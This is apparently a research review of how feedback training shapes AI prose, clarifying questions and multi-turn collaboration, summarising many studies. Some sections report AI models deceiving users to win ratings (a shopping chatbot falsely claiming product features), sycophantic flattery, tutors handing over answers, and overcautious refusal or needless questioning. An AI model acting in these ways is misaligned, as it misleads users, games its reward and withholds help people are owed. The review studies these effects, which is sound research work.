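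Chakrabarty and others had earlier described AI prose as full of clichés, purple passages and needless exposition. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) then compared it with the work of 28 trained writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They had no time limit and were paid $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

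Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people without the writers' training. The writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, while the general readers chose it about 57% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

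In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges and experts gave different reasons for their choices. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The experts discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. The experts were also more likely to reject a passage the more strongly an AI-detection program flagged it, and clichés explained about 16% of that link. Lay judges did not penalise flagged passages.

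The general readers also disagreed with one another about quality almost as much as if they had chosen at random, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. If a developer averaged thousands of such choices, individual tastes would largely cancel out, leaving what the readers had in common, which seems to be a mild liking for prose that is easy to read. Averaging the experts' choices would lose something too, since they agreed only moderately, but the result would favour different writing.

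### Can a reward model learn literary taste?

Even where readers agree on literary quality, a reward model might miss it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The test excludes pairs with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity and style, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three favoured the same text.

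Four standard reward models picked the favoured text 52.7% of the time, and 14 language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would score 50%. The 52.7% may be slightly off, because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65% across both languages. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 81.8% for this type, but that was one model's score in English.

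These reward models may have failed because they had learned from the wrong ratings. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt and readers vote. They balanced the pairs by length, because longer stories had won 65% of the time. The best standard reward model then picked the more popular of two new stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training. So a standard reward model can learn a taste in fiction from enough examples of it.

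That taste belongs to Reddit's voters. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. A reward model trained on MFA writers' choices might learn something quite different, and collecting those choices wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts $7.50 for each comparison of quality, so one expert judgement on each of 43,827 pairs would cost about $330,000 at that rate.

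It is less clear whether reasoning helps a reward model judge fiction. Reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench to 72%, but the best model on WritingPreferenceBench uses it. Fein and colleagues trained their reasoning model on explanations that GPT-4.1 generated for readers' votes, without access to the readers' own reasons. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) instead trains reward models on critiques written by people, and uses LitBench as one of its tests. If the critiques give the raters' real reasons, they could preserve some of the information that a choice between two texts leaves out.

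In some pairs of texts, neither is better. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests, and found that reward models matched people's average scores less closely when people rated the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is automatic, because similar scores leave less difference to predict. But if a reward model scores two equally liked stories differently, training will favour one of them for a reason that did not come from the raters.

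### Fine-tuning on one author's books

The second half of Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment provides the strongest argument that the models themselves are not the limit. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short excerpts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author, training it to write an excerpt from a summary of it. They excluded the passages on which the human writers' assignments were based. The training was pure imitation, with no ratings. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage over the human one. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

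| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The experts reversed their verdict on both questions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report larger expert majorities on quality, 82.7% for the human writers before fine-tuning and 62% for AI after it. Their figures may be higher because they count the majority verdict on each pair. An AI detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and the results were no better for authors with more published work.

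GPT-4o could therefore write prose that trained writers admired after a small amount of extra training on the right examples, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain its usual style. Pooled feedback may be holding the writing back, because it trains chatbots on the combined judgements of many people, while a novelist's books reflect one person's style. In that case, a developer who wanted better fiction would do well to stop averaging those judgements. Thirty models tuned to thirty authors might also differ from one another far more than thirty answers from one chatbot do, though the study did not measure this.

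The experiment supports that view without proving it. Fine-tuning may have removed habits that came from feedback, but it also trained the model on thousands of words by the author it had to imitate. The bland default style could equally have come from the example answers in OpenAI's own supervised fine-tuning. Trained writers could test which explanation is right by judging one model's prose from before and after the feedback stage. If the earlier version already impressed them, feedback would be the cause.

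The contest also tested imitation, which is a narrower skill than authorship. The model received an outline and a voice to copy, while the human writers had to work in a voice that was not their own. Passages of 450 words can't show whether a model could sustain a novel or invent a new style. All the models in the contest date from 2024, so trained writers might judge the leading models of late 2026 differently, with or without fine-tuning.

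## How ratings of single replies shape conversation

Raters usually judge one reply at a time, even when they hold a whole conversation, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Training on these judgments uses a next-turn reward, which scores a single reply and ignores how the conversation goes afterwards. The argument that feedback determines how well people and models work together starts from this limitation. A question such as "Who is this for?" looks unfinished beside a full answer, so raters prefer the answer, and the model learns to guess what the user wants.

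Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters who see only the next reply can't easily tell how useful a question will be, and may favour complete answers that presume too much. Several later papers treat this idea as established.

### When a guess wins the rating

Suppose a user types "Write a toast for Saturday". The occasion could be a wedding, a retirement party or a birthday, and the model's best guess is right 40% of the time. The model can write a toast based on that guess or ask what the occasion is. When raters compare the two replies, 70% pick the toast.

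If the right toast is worth 10 points to the user, the effort of answering a short question subtracts 1, and the effort of reading the wrong toast and explaining the mistake subtracts 4, then asking first is worth 9 points over the whole conversation. Guessing is worth 10 points when right and 6 when wrong, for an average of $10 - 0.6 \times 4 = 7.6$. The user does better when the model asks, but training on the ratings favours guessing. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A model that asked half the time before training would then ask about once in 4,800 requests.

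With these numbers, asking is better only if the guess would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the user had typed "Write a toast for my sister's wedding", a good assistant might just write one. Raters could take this into account only by imagining the rest of the conversation.

The example also assumes that the raters don't know the occasion. A rater who had written the prompt would see that a wedding toast was no use for a retirement party. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, yet Movva and colleagues found that they still favoured direct advice over a clarifying question.

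### Grounding acts before and after preference training

Grounding acts are moves that check or build shared understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studied three kinds, namely clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see". The researchers took 300 conversations between people, split equally among emotional support, English lessons and requests for charitable donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages.

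The models' messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In one English lesson, a student compared being class leader to being a president or mayor, and the teacher asked whether that was like being head girl. GPT-3.5 instead replied that this was great to hear and a big responsibility.

Shaikh and colleagues tested which stage of training widens the gap. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on example conversations and then trained it with DPO, saving ten versions during each stage. They used Cohen's kappa to measure whether each version used grounding acts in the same places as people did. More supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement, but more DPO lowered it, with an average correlation of −0.79.

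The reason may lie in the preference data. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two answers to a prompt, an answer with a question would lose about 58% of the time to one without. Training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. However, the researchers counted questions of any kind, so the figures may include rhetorical questions and closing offers of more help.

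An AI model supplied those preference labels, so they don't show what people like. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, including the HH-RLHF dataset. Agreement fell by 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO, so the decline also occurs with human ratings.

But lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer questions. The table shows how often each act appeared in the emotional support conversations and how well the two stages of Mistral agreed with people about where to use it.

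| Grounding act | People | Mistral after fine-tuning | Mistral after DPO | Kappa, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 → 0.19 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 → 0.10 |

After DPO, the model asked fewer follow-up questions but slightly more clarifying ones, and it acknowledged what people said more often than the human supporters did, so preference training did not simply stop it from asking. The margins of error on the kappa figures overlap, so the steady decline across saved versions is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison. Even two people reached an average kappa of only about 0.37 on these conversations, and nobody tested whether closer agreement with people made the conversations more useful.

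### Judging a reply by what follows

A direct test of the argument would change only how much of the later conversation counts toward the reward during training. Zhang and colleagues came close to this with a rating scheme in which people answer the model's question and read its next reply before judging the question. When a request is ambiguous, several raters who mean different things by it do this, and the scheme prefers the response that gives the most raters what they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

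Zhang and colleagues designed the scheme for people but tested it with simulated users. They used Google searches that human annotators had answered differently, and each simulated user wanted one of those answers. The researchers trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, using different rankings of the candidate questions. One ranking came from an ordinary reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and another depended on whether the simulated users ended up with the answers they wanted. Training on the user-based ranking raised the final answers' F1 score, which measures their overlap with the expected answers on a scale from 0 to 100, by 4.4 to 5.6 points more than training on the reward model's ranking.

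The ranking based on later turns did better in the comparison, but it also used the correct answers, which the ordinary reward model didn't have. Deciding when to ask proved harder than deciding what to ask. One of the models learned to choose between asking and answering, and its choices matched human labels of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

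### CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and apply the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. They define the multiturn-aware reward for a reply $m$, after a conversation $h$ with a user whose goal is $g$, as

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $f$ is one way the conversation might continue, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. The reward for a reply is the average score over the conversations it could lead to.

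Sampling those continuations with real people would be slow and expensive, so GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It knows the user's goal, but its instructions tell it to make vague requests at first, keep its effort low and sometimes make mistakes. For each candidate reply, the system samples three continuations, looks up to two turns ahead and averages their scores. The score of a conversation is roughly

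$$R^* \approx \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's score}.$$

Task success might be the share of a program's tests that pass, or how closely a finished document resembles a target article. The middle term subtracts points for the text the user has to read and write. In the setting used for documents, 2,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.2 points. The last term is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement, and no part of the reward uses human ratings.

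Wu and colleagues used it to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the original model and a copy prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the version with the most interactive results solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted copy. Its documents scored 36.8 out of 100 for similarity to the target, compared with 35.0. Its interactivity score on the document task rose much more, from 62 to 92, but an AI judge had also rewarded interactivity during training.

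The best evidence about looking ahead comes from an experiment on the document task that varied only the reward. Some copies of the model trained on scores for the immediate reply, while others trained on rewards that also covered the next one, two or three turns. The copies trained to look ahead produced better documents, less text to read and more interactive conversations. One of the copies scored on immediate replies used the same mixture of task success, length and interactivity as CollabLLM, so the improvement over that copy should come from the reward's longer horizon.

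In a coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, although the user requested neither. Another reply asks which options the user wants. An AI judge of helpfulness scored the complete code higher, as the raters did in the toast example, so the preference for answers that look finished is not limited to human raters. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, which led to code that passed all the tests.

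The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a reading test outside its training data, a version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### What people made of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant worked with CollabLLM, the original Llama model or the prompted copy, without knowing which. They had to exchange at least eight turns with the assistant and then rate the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

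The paper reports that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The first figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of the people who used CollabLLM rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. The average ratings were much closer. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary by the researchers, reports that CollabLLM beat the better baseline by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, and saved 129 seconds. With about 67 people per assistant, differences in rating this small could easily be due to chance.

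The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have found them better. The minimum of eight turns may also have favoured an assistant that kept the conversation going, because nobody could accept a good first draft and leave. CollabLLM had a clearer advantage over the prompted copy, which was simply told to ask questions. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6% sooner, and one participant criticised the prompted copy for asking "the same questions over and over".

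No group in the study used a model that the researchers had trained on single-turn rewards. Microsoft says the original Llama model had such training, but CollabLLM was also trained further on multi-turn tasks, including on conversations generated with GPT-4o. Any of that further training could have helped, whether or not the reward accounted for later turns.

Wu and colleagues also didn't vary who supplied the reward. Their simulations show that a longer horizon can help without any human ratings, but not that the horizon matters more than the source of the judgement. To test which matters more, researchers would need to train four copies of one model, each with a different combination of judge (human or AI) and what is judged (single replies or whole conversations).

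### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Guessing should cause the most problems when users reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over several turns. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn to each of 15 models. The experiment included more than 200,000 conversations, counting the controls.

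Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Giving them all the pieces in a single message lowered it by only about 5%, so rewording the instructions wasn't the main problem. Across ten runs of each conversation, scores at the 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

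Laban and colleagues found that models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those attempts. Feedback that rewards complete-looking replies could have taught them this. But the experiment tested only fully trained models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that models can do the tasks but misread what a particular user means, because people leave things out and models assume they want what an average user would. If so, better training or larger models can't solve the problem alone, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on complete instructions and 48.5% on instructions split across turns. When another model first rewrote the conversation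 as one complete instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6%, recovering a little over half the loss.

This explanation overlaps with the one it is meant to replace, because Liu and colleagues call early guessing a rational response to training for helpfulness and to the penalties RLHF often gives evasive replies. Their point about missing information also fits this test poorly, since the simulated user supplies all of it by the end unless the model finds the answer first.

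Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) show in *Found in Conversation* that further training can close most of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn performance. They trained one copy of a model, which received a request over several turns, to match the answers of another copy that received the whole request at once. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

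A model's earlier replies also seem to harm its later answers. When an experiment in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed those replies and kept only the user's messages, performance on split maths problems partly recovered. A wrong guess can therefore make later answers worse, as well as taking the user time to read. This may also partly explain why rewriting the conversation works, since the rules that Liu and colleagues generated for the rewriting model included ignoring the assistant's replies.

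### Single-turn rewards without human raters

Training without human ratings can also make models worse at revising their answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems with a verifiable reward for a single answer. They then told it to try again whenever it was wrong, for up to five attempts. In about 70% of the cases where it never succeeded, it gave exactly the same wrong answer five times.

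Models that other developers had trained with single-turn rewards showed a similar change. The proportion of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in another with 1.5 billion. Some repetition is a predictable result of training that concentrates probability on fewer answers. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, the chance that two independent attempts match is

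$$\sum_y q(y)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 50% of the time and five others 10% of the time each. Two attempts will give the same answer 30% of the time. If training raises the most common answer to 90% and lowers the others to 2% each, two attempts will agree 81% of the time. This helps if the most common answer is right, but if it is wrong, a second attempt will usually repeat it. Asking the model to try again could change the probabilities, but single-turn training never rewards it for responding to such a request.

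Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained models on conversations that contained such requests. They rewarded later successes less and penalized repeated answers. This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14% and preserved performance on the first attempt. The experiment tests only part of the collaboration argument, because it measures whether models repeat mistakes and not whether they fail to ask questions. But it shows that rewarding a single reply can harm later turns even when the reward comes from an automatic check.

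### Rewards for whole conversations in 2026

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a model to predict the final outcome and use its probabilities to give each turn a score. The calculation resembles the one in DPO. If turn $k$ has the score $s_k$ and the whole conversation earns the reward $R$, that turn receives

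$$R_k = R\,\frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}.$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how evenly the turns share the reward. With $\eta$ at 1, three turns with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive about 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. A very small $\eta$ gives almost all of it to the highest-scoring turn, while a very large $\eta$ divides it equally.

Wang and colleagues tested this method with simulated users in maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice. In tutoring, the method raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points over training on the final outcome alone, depending on the training algorithm. Three experts also identified the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method matched 48 of those 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. This suggests that training can find the useful turns without people labelling each one.

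Tutoring is a hard case for ratings of single replies because a good tutor often withholds the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) reward a tutor for what a simulated student can do after the lesson. The student attempts a new version of the problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so it can use only what it wrote itself. They also penalise any lesson in which the tutor says something false or hands over the solution.

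A small tutor model handed over the solution in 61% of lessons without those rules and 31% with them. The simulated student learned about equally in both cases. With the reward based on the whole conversation, handing over the solution no longer raised it but didn't lower it either, so the reward alone wasn't enough to make the model teach instead of giving the answer.

Even that reward covered only a single lesson. After training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%. But it stopped assigning independent work altogether, because the benefits would come in later lessons that the reward didn't cover. The same problem could arise in any work where people benefit after the conversation is over.

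Rewards that cover more of a conversation also have to balance the value of a question against the trouble of answering it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that a model became much too reluctant to answer when its reward had no penalty for declining answerable questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes models for extra turns in a test of when to seek clarification. K2-Think V2 often reached the right answer but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, an older model without explicit reasoning, beat every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro on the test's main measure of avoidable loss.

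These problems persist in newer models. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) reports that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice". *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, in conversations where users add to or change their requests. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% from its single-turn level. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds similar losses in systems that look up documents before answering, though at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance.

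Some limits that seem to be set by training are only defaults that a prompt can change. In one tutoring test, Macina and colleagues gave models either a plain prompt or one that stated the marking criteria. With the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8's score for rigour rose from 0.48 to 0.92, while the tutor they had trained themselves scored 0.67 with the same prompt. They also attribute models' readiness to answer partly to pretraining text, in which an answer usually follows a question. Single-turn feedback may therefore have strengthened a tendency that base models already had.

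## Trials with people: does the training decide how well they work with AI?

Most tests of rewards for whole conversations use simulated users, which have a fixed goal and answer nearly every question. Real users get bored, misjudge the help they receive and differ in how well they use it. Trials with people show that training can change what users achieve, but the task, the user's skill and the interface can too.

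### Training a model to ask better questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to help people who leave details out of image requests. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user that had the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description recovered, so the training involved no human ratings.

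With patient simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions but left its guesses about as good as before.

The researchers then had 76 people use both versions, for three rounds each. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The table gives averages per round. The last row shows how much closer the questions brought the image to the photograph, compared with an image made from the participant's first prompt. Closeness is measured by a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

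| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens generated by the model | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model asked fewer yes/no questions and more that called for a description. People gave it longer answers and hedged less. It also used far less hidden reasoning, which explains the drop in tokens. Its advantage was clear in rounds where people answered three to five questions, but not in rounds where they answered one or none. We would expect this pattern if its questions were responsible for the advantage.

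The gain in similarity nearly doubled but was still small, and the score doesn't show whether participants liked the picture better. Participants could also keep looking at the photograph, while somebody who wants a logo may not know what they want until they see it. The trial also didn't test whether the assistant would stop asking at the right time, because it kept asking until the participant wanted to stop. When it could decide when to stop with simulated users, it tended to stop too early.

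The trial used the original Qwen model as its comparison, so it can't show that training on ratings of single replies would have done worse. CollabLLM's user study had the same limitation.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the timing of feedback more directly. In their main example, a shopping chatbot can see every product's features and the customer can't. A customer who rates the chat as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In simplified form, the two possible rewards are

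$$R_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad R_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)].$$

Here $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth if the facts are $s$, $b$ is the customer's beliefs after the chat, and $w$ comes from a simulation of the outcome that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. One television has only a 10% chance of having the resolution the customer needs, but the chatbot says it does, and the customer becomes 90% sure. The immediate reward is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the hindsight reward is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. An honest answer would lead to no purchase and a reward of 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer under immediate feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

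Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B with each kind of feedback. An AI judge supplied the preferences for both, but it saw the simulated outcome only when giving hindsight feedback. They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers used these decisions to measure regret.

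| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. That rating correlated significantly with the value of the purchase for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

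This is the best evidence from people that the form of feedback matters, because the two copies differed in little else. But the chatbot had unusual power over customers, who had no other way to check a product's features and chose from a short list of questions with answers the researchers had generated in advance. Because an AI judge provided the training feedback, the trial doesn't show how much real customers' ratings would have distorted the chatbot's behaviour.

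### Approval without benefit

The shoppers eventually found out whether the chatbot had misled them, but someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model over eight turns. One version of the model endorsed the participant's actions and the other disapproved of them.

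On a 7-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" than the others. They were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, gave similar results. Telling participants whether the advice came from a person or an AI system did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

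Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from the disapproving model making people more self-critical. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but they are close enough to make the size of the earlier effect less certain.

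Longer use did have an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or use no AI. Those assigned a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions afterwards than those assigned a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. Another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

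Training a model on choices like these would reinforce sycophancy. Suppose the model uses the three styles equally often before this training, and people's choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry formula. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal model would be sycophantic at least 86% of the time, however the other 45.4% of people divided between the remaining styles. The friend who never gets an apology doesn't rate the conversation, so the reward doesn't include the harm to them. OpenAI suspected that its thumbs-up signal had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in this way. However, neither research team trained a model on its participants' choices, so the experiments establish that the incentive exists but didn't test its effect on a finished assistant.

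Data from ordinary use point in the same direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that they could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

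The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier answer. The thumbs-up result is only a correlation, and users who click the button may differ from those who don't. Some users may also have good reasons to want a decision made for them.

### When people and AI do worse together

The evidence suggests that training does not determine how well people work with AI, since how much the same model helps varies by task and user. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, so a $g$ of 0.5 is a gap of half a standard deviation.

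People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). The combination did better than people alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, perhaps because people sometimes overruled good advice.

Most of those studies predate chatbots, but an update in October 2026 finds the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI alone.

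Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, and people can divide the work this way without retraining the model. But studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of what the agents had extracted. Neither meta-analysis compares models by their feedback training, so training could still explain some of the variation between studies.

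### What the user brings

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate skill at a task from skill at working with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o improved people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The gap between the models shrank from 32 points to about six when they worked with people.

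In this trial, people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, unlike the average pair in the meta-analyses. Being able to converse with the AI may be part of the reason. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which people received fixed advice and couldn't reply, the pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and the AI systems also differed, so this is only weak evidence that the interface matters.

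People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the correlation was moderate (0.34). It was 0.64 in a subgroup with more questions per person. Even in that subgroup, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they did alone. People whose prompts took more account of what information the AI had and needed also did better with it, but not significantly better alone. This doesn't prove that taking the AI's perspective helped, because the researchers scored perspective-taking from the prompts themselves, and a clear prompt gets a better answer whatever the writer was thinking.

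In a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, but most of the benefit went to people who were good at getting, filtering and checking its answers. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject narrowed the differences.

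### Stronger models and different interfaces

People don't always produce better work with a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Expert graders found that access to any model improved quality, but people with newer models produced no better work than people with older ones, even though the models' unaided work kept improving. Participants may have stopped once a draft seemed good enough.

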